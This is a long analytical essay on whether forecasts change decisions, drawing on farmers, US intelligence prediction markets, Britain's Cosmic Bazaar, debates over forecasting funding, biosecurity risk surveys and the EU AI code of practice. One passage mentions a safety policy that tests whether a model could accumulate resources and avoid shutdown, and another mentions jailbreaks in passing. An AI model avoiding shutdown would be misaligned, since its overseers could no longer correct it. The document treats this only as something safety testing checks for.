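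The researchers could see these effects because they knew what each farmer had expected. The same forecast can lead farmers who expected worse to plant more and farmers who expected better to plant less, so the average may hardly change. Researchers studying forecasts in an AI company would also need to record what its leaders believed beforehand. Otherwise, they might conclude that the forecasts had no effect when the forecasts had in fact delayed some releases and sped up others.

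The forecast was useful despite being wrong in one year out of four because the farmers had to make the decision anyway, had other crops to choose from, and would gain or lose from the result themselves. By 2024 the same forecast was going to 850,000 farmers in the state, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. An AI developer also has to decide whether to release a model, but other people would bear much of the harm from an accident, and no forecaster of AI accidents can show the developer fifty years of backtests.

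### Triggers agreed in advance

Getting people to act on forecasts can be worth more than improving the forecasts. In the earlier example, the broad warnings gave a 12% risk for one release in five, and they saved the developer an average of 2.8 per release because it delayed every release they flagged. As an illustration, if the developer delayed only 27% of the flagged releases (the adoption rate from the American cities), the warnings would save less than 0.8 per release. Even a perfect forecaster would save only 2.1 if the developer acted on its warnings 27% of the time, which is less than the broad warnings save when the developer always acts on them.

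A trigger is a rule, agreed beforehand, that a certain forecast will lead to a certain action. Aid agencies in Bangladesh have used triggers for floods, releasing cash to households when a forecast passes an agreed level instead of waiting for the damage.

Without a trigger, leaders have to notice the forecast, believe it, agree on a response and find the money, all when a delay is most expensive and everyone who would lose by it has a reason to attack the forecast. A trigger lets them settle these arguments before anyone knows whom the forecast will hurt. For example, the developer could decide in January to delay any release to which an outside forecaster gives more than a 5% risk of an accident, and set aside staff for the extra tests. If a 12% forecast arrives in June, the delay begins unless somebody overrules it and takes responsibility for doing so. The same inertia that stopped cities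 from sending useful letters now helps keep the precaution in place. It also no longer matters much whether the leaders find good news more convincing than bad.

Some arguments remain, though. If a forecast of 5.1% would delay a valuable product and one of 4.9% would not, staff have a reason to pressure the forecaster, reword the question or find a model that gives a lower forecast. The rule therefore has to name the forecaster, the question and the date in advance. Someone outside the company also has to be able to check whether it followed the rule, since a company that writes its own rule can change it the week before a release.

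A trigger also acts as quickly on a false forecast as on a true one, so it suits precautions that do little damage or are easy to reverse. A developer can end a mistaken delay after a month with little harm done, but a government that automatically puts its missile forces on alert may frighten a rival into doing the same before anyone has checked the forecast. And a trigger can cover only dangers that someone anticipated when writing the rule.

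### Too much trust and too little

Hendrycks and colleagues' early warning about over-reliance has some experimental support. For *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to predict what it would be in a month. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to each other. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than their first ones. The managers who talked to each other became more cautious and more accurate.

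The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the headline implies, because the experiment covered only one company's share and the optimists would have looked better if its price had risen more. The extra confidence is more worrying, because it didn't depend on how the price moved. A leader who becomes surer of a wrong estimate is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

People also find it hard to tell when a task is too hard for a tool. The consulting firm BCG reports an experiment with GPT-4 in which about 90% of users did better on a creative task. On a business problem beyond the model's abilities, users did 23% worse than people without it. An official who has learned to trust an automated forecaster on elections may likewise not think to question its forecasts about AI progress.

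*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), measures how much people change their beliefs when an AI makes a recommendation and they don't know how reliable it is. Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the recommendation, people who were nearly certain hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them. They changed them more when it disagreed. People with intermediate beliefs changed theirs less.

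This is close to the reverse of what a simple calculation would suggest. Someone who knows that an AI is right three times out of four should move 25 points from a starting belief of 50%, but only about 9 points from 95%. The participants didn't know the AI's reliability, so their reactions weren't necessarily mistakes. The result still offers some hope that a contrary recommendation might persuade a leader who is convinced that a rival is about to attack or has a dangerous model nearly ready, although a wrong recommendation would be just as persuasive.

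This is harder to reconcile with Ming's finding that the nine people who checked a guess with the model did far worse than people without AI. The difference may be that Ming's participants controlled the conversation. Someone who already has an answer can ask a chatbot leading questions until it supports that answer, but can't do this with a recommendation they are simply given. If so, a government would do better to send everyone the same written forecast before a meeting than to give each minister a chatbot.

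Psychologists call the opposite problem algorithm aversion. People who see an algorithm make a mistake tend to stop using it, even if it is still more accurate than the alternative. This is especially likely with forecasts of rare disasters, because most correct warnings look like mistakes. When a forecaster correctly estimates a 12% risk, nothing happens 88% of the time. If a developer ignored the first five such warnings, there would be a 53% chance of no accident, after which few people would pay attention to a sixth.

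A crisis makes both problems worse, since leaders have no time to check a tool's record and must judge it by how convincing its output sounds or by its most recent error. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Such a delay may be wise when deciding whether to release a model, but it could be disastrous if missiles have been launched. Leaders would probably judge a forecast better if they had seen the same tool's forecasts on routine matters, including the wrong ones, over the previous year.

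### The trial that matters most

None of these experiments gave automated forecasts to AI policymakers or AI company staff and then measured their decisions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) had online participants play city managers who revised their forecasts after advice from an AI or a human expert. The mayors were real, but they learned about a cheap, uncontroversial policy that had already worked elsewhere, whereas delaying a flagship model is expensive and controversial and has no such record.

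A trial on model releases would be almost impossible. If forecasts raised the share of risky releases that companies delay from 30% to 40%, about the size of the effect on the mayors, researchers would need roughly 360 risky releases with forecasts and 360 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The leading companies together make far fewer risky releases than that in a year.

A company makes hundreds of smaller decisions, such as whether to extend a safety test, give a customer early access or let an AI agent use a new tool. It could attach forecasts to a random half of these, record what staff expected beforehand, and see whether they chose differently when they had a forecast. The same design could compare forecasts that staff are free to ignore with forecasts that trigger an action agreed in advance. The experiment would take a year or two and cost little, but it would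 show only whether people act on the forecasts. Finding out whether their actions prevented any harm would take far longer, because most of the decisions would have turned out fine either way.

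## What governments did with the forecasting platforms they had

American intelligence agencies had their own forecasting platform for ten years and hardly used it. In 2010, the office that oversees the agencies, together with their research arm, IARPA, opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade contracts on world events, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. They traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

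One official estimated in an interview that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the prediction market. The estimate leaves out analysts who changed a draft after seeing the market's price but didn't cite it. That may have been common, because the same official said that the rules for documenting sources made the forecasts awkward to cite. But even if the true number were five times higher, it would be at most 100 reports in ten years.

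The market closed because nobody wanted to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. The funding ran out in 2020.

From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also ran a tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament and later gave rise to the company Good Judgment. The project asked members of the public for probabilities directly, trained them to use base rates, put them in teams and gave extra weight to superforecasters. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the classified market. The agencies circulated its training course among their analysts, but none of the officials in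 the interview study knew of any attempt to put the project's forecasts into a finished report. In *Superforecasting*, a 2015 public talk, Tetlock said that senior intelligence officials had opposed the tournament from the start and that younger staff had pushed it through.

Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, list fourteen American forecasting programs since 1994, most of which have ended. They argue that the researchers often had no particular user in mind, and that officials find it harder to see the benefit of a better forecast than of a stealth aircraft. They also blame the funding gap between when research agencies stop paying for a technology and when it is mature enough for other agencies to adopt. The list makes the record look a little worse than it was, because research programs usually end after a few years even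 when they succeed.

### Why officials said the forecasts went unused

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 current and former officials between June 2021 and May 2022. The officials ranged from regional analysts to a national security advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier work on technology, risk and bureaucracy, and counted the officials whose answers fitted each. Most officials gave more than one explanation.

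| Explanation | Officials | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was in charge of them |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 14 (56%) | The numbers didn't help leaders decide anything |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Few people knew how well the platforms had done |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
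| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People don't trust a method they don't know |

The complaints about bureaucracy were partly about ownership and partly about status. On ownership, one official said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The market also gave a junior analyst's forecast the same weight as a senior analyst's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. Another official thought that middle managers would fear a record of the times they had been wrong. If so, a market that worked well gave them more reason to avoid it.

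One official explained the lack of interest by arguing that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is often correct, because both numbers may be on the same side of the probability at which the decision would change. Other officials blamed the questions. One said the tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their designers asked about things they could measure. Another found the forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant, and expected them to remain among the documents that policymakers intend to read but rarely do.

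This seems to contradict what Ciocca and colleagues found, even though the two publications share some quotations and so must draw on some of the same interviews. The officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed most immediately wanted explicit percentages in place of words like "likely", which American intelligence standards define as anything from 55% to 80%. When the interviewers asked what "moderately likely" meant, most answers were between 50% and 75%. But an official may well prefer "70%" to "likely" in a report they have to read anyway, and still see no reason to visit a separate platform to find the number.

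Some officials had never heard that the platforms' forecasts were accurate. One former user of intelligence tools said they had ignored the forecasts as an analyst because they thought the market was a pastime for bored colleagues without a real job.

Most of the officials who mentioned lack of interest thought a single senior sponsor would solve the problem, preferably one with a budget. They expected analysts to start including the crowd's forecast if an important reader asked to see it. One official suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that the president receives. Like the American cities' existing letters, the brief is sent whether or not it includes forecasts. Another official thought that a few stories about forecasts that had changed a major decision would persuade analysts more than any study of accuracy.

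Fifteen of the 25 would go further and require analysts to mention any relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. This is a milder version of a trigger, because the forecast would automatically lead to a written response but not to an action. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality.

The percentages in the table need some caution. With only 25 people, the order of the top three explanations means very little, although the gap between those three and the other two is too large to be chance. The researchers found their interviewees through forecasting projects, their own contacts and referrals, so the group probably liked forecasting more than most officials do. The main question also asked for the best way to make new forecasting programs permanent, so people would naturally talk about sponsors and incentives and be unlikely to say that the old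 program deserved to close.

The 8% for transparency is probably too low a guide to how officials would react to AI, because few people had used the market enough to worry about how it worked. When the researchers asked separately what information should accompany a forecast, most answers were about the method, and others were about who the forecasters were. Ciocca and colleagues add that people distrust AI because its output seems to come from a black box.

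### Was the market better than the analysts?

Officials who ignored the market may have had a good reason, because the evidence that it beat ordinary intelligence analysis is weak. The main comparison, published in 2018, used 99 questions based on 41 intelligence reports. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of percentages, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities they implied. For each question, an analyst made a personal forecast before reading the report, then estimated the probability it implied and adjusted that estimate for later news. On average, the market's forecasts were 30 percentage points away from the outcome and the reports' implied forecasts were 42 points away.

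Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and found that the readers' personal forecasts gave a different result. The table gives Brier scores, so lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Forecast the reader thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
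| Reader's own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers, each working alone, were about as accurate as a market with thousands of members. After reading the reports they did somewhat better than the market, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Mandel suspects that the reports scored badly because of how readers translated them into forecasts. People who have just written down their own forecast find it hard to set aside, and the readers' estimates of what the reports implied correlated at 0.52 with their personal forecasts. Some of that correlation is to be expected, since readers and report writers who know the same facts should often agree. Scores also varied widely among the five readers, with Brier scores for personal forecasts ranging from 0.145 for the best reader to 0.362 for the worst.

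The market's members also had the advantage of choosing which questions to answer and when to update, while analysts get their topics from managers and write to a deadline. Mandel concludes that the data neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from prediction markets.

The same data also show that readers sometimes disagreed widely about what the reports implied. On 83 questions, at least two readers had estimated what the report implied, and on 22 of those their estimates were at least 50 points apart. Some of this may be careless reading, but these readers were experienced analysts, and a busy minister would be unlikely to do better. Even if a report's writers knew more than the market did, their knowledge did not reliably reach the reader.

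The tournament's results are stronger evidence for crowd forecasting, but people often misquote them. Ciocca and colleagues describe a lead of 25–30% over the classified prediction market, which nobody has shown to be better than the reports. The popular, less careful version is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%. In an online discussion of the study behind this claim, Oliver points out that its forecasts came from thousands of ordinary participants in the project, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters.

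An agency could therefore reasonably have doubted the market in 2019, but failing to test it is harder to defend. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way. This is easy in principle, but the agencies seldom allow such tests. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that American intelligence agencies don't systematically check the accuracy of their own estimates. Without that baseline, nobody can show that a new tool is more accurate. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in the agencies resist scientific measurement of forecasts and would rather have colleagues review the analysis critically.

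Doubts about the evidence don't explain most of the neglect either. The officials who mentioned accuracy mostly said that their colleagues didn't know the platforms' record, not that anyone had studied it and judged it poor.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date or how far Covid rates would fall. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. The site ranks participants by accuracy and offers no prize other than a high ranking.

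Cosmic Bazaar avoids several of the American market's problems. It is unclassified, so more people can use it, and it asks for probabilities directly instead of making people trade. It also has an owner, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who runs it and sets standards for more than 1,700 intelligence analysts across the British government. The government's page on the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports this official's work, lists crowd forecasting among the organisation's projects.

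Ciocca and colleagues present the British platform as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many people take part. They count 19,000 forecasts by November 2021. But the American market collected ten times as many over its life and still had almost no effect on reports, so participation is a poor measure of influence. They give no example of a British decision that changed because of a forecast. There may be some, since governments keep much of their intelligence work secret, but the public evidence shows only that the platform is popular with British officials. Perry World House, the university center that published their roadmap, had campaigned for a new American platform and so had a reason to present the British one as a success.

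Cosmic Bazaar was still running in February 2023, when it had 2,000 forecasters and had started working with INFER, an American platform that opened a year earlier. INFER (2023) announced that the two platforms would post identical questions about science and technology and compare the answers. INFER was meant to be the American agencies' second attempt at a forecasting platform. A laboratory at the University of Maryland built it with a private company, starting with a public site for questions on subjects such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Two more sites, one of them for defense and intelligence staff, were due later in 2022. The public site has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, named after a think tank outside the government.

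The officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave, on average, a 74% chance that the American government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. That period ends in 2032, but the forecast would be hard to resolve because, by a loose definition of "adopt", the government had already adopted one in 2010.

### What automation would change

None of these platforms used modern language models, so what follows is an inference from how officials treated human forecasts, and it may be wrong.

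Automation alone is unlikely to be enough, because American agencies have tried it before in three programs, all of which ended. DARPA, the military's research agency, ran an automated system for monitoring and forecasting crises from 2008 to 2018. IARPA paid for automatic warnings based on public data from 2012 to 2015, and from 2016 to 2020 it ran a competition in which human forecasters worked with machines. Current systems have the advantage that they can answer almost any question an analyst types in and explain the answer in ordinary language.

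Automated forecasting should help most with relevance. A prediction market needs staff to write the questions and enough members to trade on them, so it suits questions that interest many people for months. An automated forecaster can answer a question that a minister asked this morning, and again with a different date or definition of success. Each forecast costs so little that a single team could run the system without waiting for a government-wide program, which would also avoid part of the ownership problem that closed the American market. The forecasts would be less reliable when the minister wants to compare policies, because automated systems have done worse on conditional questions.

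Written reasons would help too. One of the officials in the interview study said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, and neither the market nor the tournament systematically collected that reasoning. A language model produces written reasons with every forecast. But because the final number is often an average of several runs, no single explanation may account for it. If one run gives 20% because a ceasefire looks stable and another gives 60% because both armies are moving supplies, an official who receives the average of 40% needs to see that disagreement, even though a summary justifying 40% would be easier to read.

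A third advantage of an automated forecaster is that it could read secret reports on a closed network without a large crowd having to see them. The tournament's public forecasters couldn't see such reports, while the classified market excluded most people who might have been good at forecasting. An automated forecaster would also avoid the scandals that come with betting. In 2003 DARPA canceled a planned market in geopolitical events a day after announcing it, because of the outcry over gambling on national security. Public markets have now revived the issue. *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) reports that Congress and the federal regulator are considering tougher rules after alleged insider bets linked to military action and classified information. Insiders who trade on a planned attack make the price more accurate, but they may also warn the target.

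Even so, a good score on public questions would not show that a forecaster handles secret material well. Intelligence reports may contain deception by a foreign government, which is rarer in the news stories these systems usually read. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report on AI in intelligence assessment from the British security research center CETaS, warns that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence.

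Doubts about an automated forecaster's accuracy should be easier to settle than doubts about the market's were. An agency could run the forecaster on the main question in every new report, keep its forecasts sealed so that they didn't influence anyone, and compare them with the analysts' forecasts a year later. This is roughly the trial Mandel wanted, and it wouldn't need a crowd. It would work only if the analysts also wrote down a percentage, because otherwise somebody would have to translate their words into numbers, and people would argue about the translation again.

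Many analysts would resist automated forecasting because it does little to reduce the threat to their status and may increase it. A language model could read ten years of old reports and give every author a rough accuracy score in an afternoon. Some analysts took part in the prediction market because they enjoyed competing, but an analyst who gets a forecast from a machine wins nothing if it is right.

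Automation could reduce the threat to analysts' reputations, because an analyst can consult an automated forecaster privately, before a manager sees the draft, and fix a mistake that would otherwise have become public. But the agency would then have no record of when the forecasts changed a report or whether the changes improved it. It could keep a log for researchers and promise not to use it in performance reviews, but this would work only if analysts believed the promise.

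Incentives are harder to change. Suppose an analyst's colleagues put the chance of a coup at 10% and an automated forecaster gives 35%. If the analyst uses the automated forecast and no coup happens, which is the more likely outcome even if 35% is correct, the analyst looks foolish. If the analyst agrees with colleagues and there is a coup, the analyst was wrong along with everyone else. A more accurate forecaster doesn't change this incentive unless managers judge people over many forecasts instead of one.

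Cautious analysts would have a reason to use AI if ignoring it became a professional failing. CETaS argues that British analysts who choose not to use AI already risk breaking the rule that an assessment should cover all the relevant material, because AI can search far more data than people can. That argument is about finding information, and somebody would have to extend it to probabilities. The American experience suggests that this takes an explicit requirement. One official told Samotin and colleagues that "the only stuff that comes out is mandated."

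Automated forecasts would still need a senior official to sponsor them. Enthusiasm for AI may make a sponsor easier to find than it was for the prediction market. The foreword to the CETaS report says that Britain's intelligence services need to keep exploiting AI to identify threats. But a leader may want AI that finds and summarizes documents faster, and not want a probability that may contradict the agency's own assessment or a score that shows a year later which was right.

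## Where forecasts have entered decisions about AI

Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good, have funded a lot of forecasting research. In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, argued that they should stop. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and said he could see no demonstrably better decisions as a result. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, responded with a list of decisions that its work had influenced, but he could give few details of the most important ones because they are confidential.

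### The dispute over $100 million

Abramovitch compares forecasting with other causes that the same donors support. Malaria charities can point to about 200,000 lives saved, and animal welfare campaigners to hundreds of millions of hens no longer in cages. He accepts that donors should sometimes gamble on projects with a small chance of an enormous benefit, but says they must then stop funding the ones that fail. He thinks forecasting has kept its funding because the donors' social circle enjoys it, since correcting a prediction market from 57% to 53% is a good game and feels like adding to the world's knowledge.

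His best evidence is how funders have spent their money. He argues that if forecasts were very useful, funders would mostly be paying teams of forecasters to answer important questions, or subsidizing markets on them, but most of the money has gone to platforms and software. Confidential successes can't explain that pattern. It does show that demand is weak, but demand can be weak even if forecasts are useful. American intelligence agencies, for example, neglected their prediction market without ever properly testing it.

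The founder of Cultivate Labs, a company that sells forecasting software, joined the argument, drawing on twenty years of experience with customers. The founder's two companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. The founder says customers left because too few employees took part or because senior leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Leaders disregarded accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget overruns when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. A seller has an obvious reason to blame the buyers, but the American officials who explained why their agencies ignored the market gave similar reasons. If the founder is right, Abramovitch is wrong about what causes the result he correctly described, and more accurate machines won't fix it.

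Rosenberg thinks Abramovitch should instead have compared forecasting research with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly over many users. Governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thinks forecasts are worth a small fraction of that money if they change people's minds about it. His example is the effect of AI on the economy. Governments will probably spend heavily on this and will rely on economists' advice, but some AI researchers think the economists are badly mistaken. A record of each group's predictions would show governments whom to trust. He adds that serious efforts to tailor forecasts to decision-makers began only a few years ago, and he concedes that their effect has so far fallen well short of his hopes.

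Abramovitch replied that a diffuse benefit can still be estimated. The institute could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its forecast had made the change. Another participant suggested tracking the share of an organization's spending that forecasts inform, then estimating how much they improve that spending. For example, if forecasts inform 1% of a $10 billion budget and make that part 5% more effective, they are worth $5 million a year. If they make it 0.1% more effective, they are worth $100,000. Nobody in the debate had measured the gain in effectiveness, so either side could choose a figure that supported its view.

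Both men have something at stake. Abramovitch pointed out that Rosenberg's job depends on forecasting being useful. Abramovitch would gain status if forecasting were useful, which makes him a more credible critic, but he too had a position to defend, having made the same case for years.

### What an outsider can check

The best-documented case on Rosenberg's list concerns Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It invited proposals for new benchmarks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The call opened in November 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*. Coefficient Giving had awarded $25 million by the time it closed the call in July 2024.

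The public write-up cites the 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which people skeptical about the danger from AI and people worried about it made similar forecasts of AI's scores on existing benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Higher scores on those benchmarks were therefore unlikely to settle their disagreement. Coefficient Giving wanted benchmarks on which a high score would worry a skeptic and a low score would reassure someone who expected disaster. It favored realistic tasks that take a professional at least a few hours.

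The tournament's forecasts of those scores turned out to be much too low, but the funder used the finding that the two camps agreed with each other, which would have been the same if both had been right. The clearest public example of a forecasting project influencing a decision about AI therefore did not depend on accurate forecasts. A tool that returned a single probability, however good, would not have helped, because it would not have shown whether the camps agreed.

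The tournament's influence on the decision is hard to determine. The write-up mentions it in footnotes, alongside several researchers' criticisms of existing benchmarks, and Rosenberg reports being told that it played a role. If it raised the chance of the call going ahead by ten percentage points, it accounted for $2.5 million of expected spending, and the benefit of that money depends on what the benchmarks achieved. The funder was also unusually receptive to forecasting, since it had already paid for forecasting platforms.

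The other cases are harder to check.

| Case | What the public can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's call for benchmarks | A write-up citing the tournament, and $25 million in grants | Whether the call would have gone ahead anyway |
| Citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND reports | The citations | A decision that changed |
| Presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office and government AI bodies in the US and UK | Rosenberg's statement | What officials did afterwards |
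| Advice to AI companies and senior US security officials | Rosenberg's statement | The question, the forecast and the decision |

Citations show that people read the forecasts. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have probably had the widest influence, because people use them to choose careers and donors use them to choose causes. But influence can also do harm. One critic of Rosenberg's reply objected that he assumed a forecast was beneficial whenever it had informed a policy. Someone who leaves medical school because of a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2027 may come to regret the decision.

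An organizer of the AI Digest survey said it was meant to establish whether AI was moving faster than people expected and to identify good forecasters, not to guide particular decisions. The 2026 edition took the organizer only 18 hours to set up, but the decision to run it was still borderline.

The confidential cases matter most for AI safety. Rosenberg says the institute has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the protections a company needs as its models become more capable. One commenter replied that the policies are weak and that the companies would have behaved the same way without the advice. The commenter added that superforecasters underrate the risk of extinction, so their advice may have made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work mostly concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks, where superforecasters and subject experts largely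 agree. That is a fair reply to the charge that the institute listened to the wrong people, but the agreement doesn't show that either group is right.

### A conditional forecast of biological risk

One of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies on the subject is public, and it comes close to what a company or regulator would need. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming AI had gained certain abilities, and again with safeguards in place.

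| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights private so that nobody could download a model and remove its protections. They would also guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. The law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

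Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show how their choices would change it. This study shows the effect of one such choice, adopting safeguards. By the median estimates, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points and undo about nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI. If an epidemic on this scale would cost $1 trillion, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of $8.5 billion a year and are worth having if they cost less than that.

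The numbers have limits as a guide to policy, though. The 0.4% applies to the whole package, including a law, which AI companies cannot pass themselves. A company deciding whether to spend more on preventing jailbreaks needs a forecast for that measure alone, in a world where DNA sellers might not screen anyone. The estimates are also rough. The median risk is higher if AI has only done well on a test than if it has actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, when one would expect the reverse. It is also unclear from the medians which part of an attack the experts thought AI would make easier. Rosenberg thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research, and gives as an example *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* by Luca Righetti, an adviser to the institute.

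Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. A government that had scheduled its DNA-screening law for the forecast date would have been years late, while one that had promised to act when a model passed the test would have been on time. A conditional forecast can therefore be useful even when forecasters are badly wrong about when its condition will be met.

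A later study raises doubts about the 1.5%, however. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that began after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although the slightly broader definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. If the first group's conditional forecast was right, this estimate should have been about five times higher. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the first came from a different group of 68 people. Perhaps people find a capability more alarming when it is hypothetical than a few months after it has arrived without a disaster.

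The second group also predicted the results of a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table shows the share who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
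|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the trial, the models made no statistically significant difference. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts, though this ranking is uncertain because the groups were small. Forecasters had earlier expected AI to take longer to pass a virology test than it did, and then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Policymakers therefore can't correct forecasts about AI and biology by always adjusting them in the same direction. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of how much today's models would help.

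Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and gave new estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By their own estimates, the median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. But they expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

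The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. If the loss were $1 trillion, eliminating the risk would be worth $50 million a year at the lower figure and $10 billion at the higher one. The range narrowed a lot after the forecasters saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, or they may have drifted toward the group.

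### What the European rules require

Some AI developers now have a formal duty to forecast. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to divide the risks from their models into tiers and describe the protections each tier would need. For each risk, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must give their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

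The code is voluntary but gives companies a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a briefing on EU digital regulation, reports that the code had 29 signatories in February, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, with full enforcement due to begin on August 2.

The estimates are useful because protections take time to build. If a company needs nine months to secure its models against theft and forecasts a 40% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, it should start now, because a test that reveals the new capability will come too late. Safety policies also rely on such tests, which measure what a model can already do. Coefficient Giving quotes a version of Anthropic's policy under which Anthropic would test whether a model could accumulate resources and avoid being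 shut down, using tasks that take an expert about two to eight hours.

However, a forecast that a tier will be reached doesn't oblige a company to do anything, because the code requires the protections only once the tier is reached. Companies have to give reasons for their estimates but don't have to score their past ones for accuracy. A company that wants to avoid attention could keep predicting that the next tier is two years away.

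The European AI Office could score the companies' estimates itself. Signatories must give the office their unredacted safety framework, which contains the estimates, within five business days of confirming the framework, and must reassess it at least once a year after releasing a model. The office could record every estimate, check it when the company reaches the next tier, and ask an automated forecaster the same question. If a company gave a 10% chance of reaching a tier within a year and the forecaster gave 60% from public information, the office would have good reason to ask whether the company knew something reassuring or was playing down the risk.

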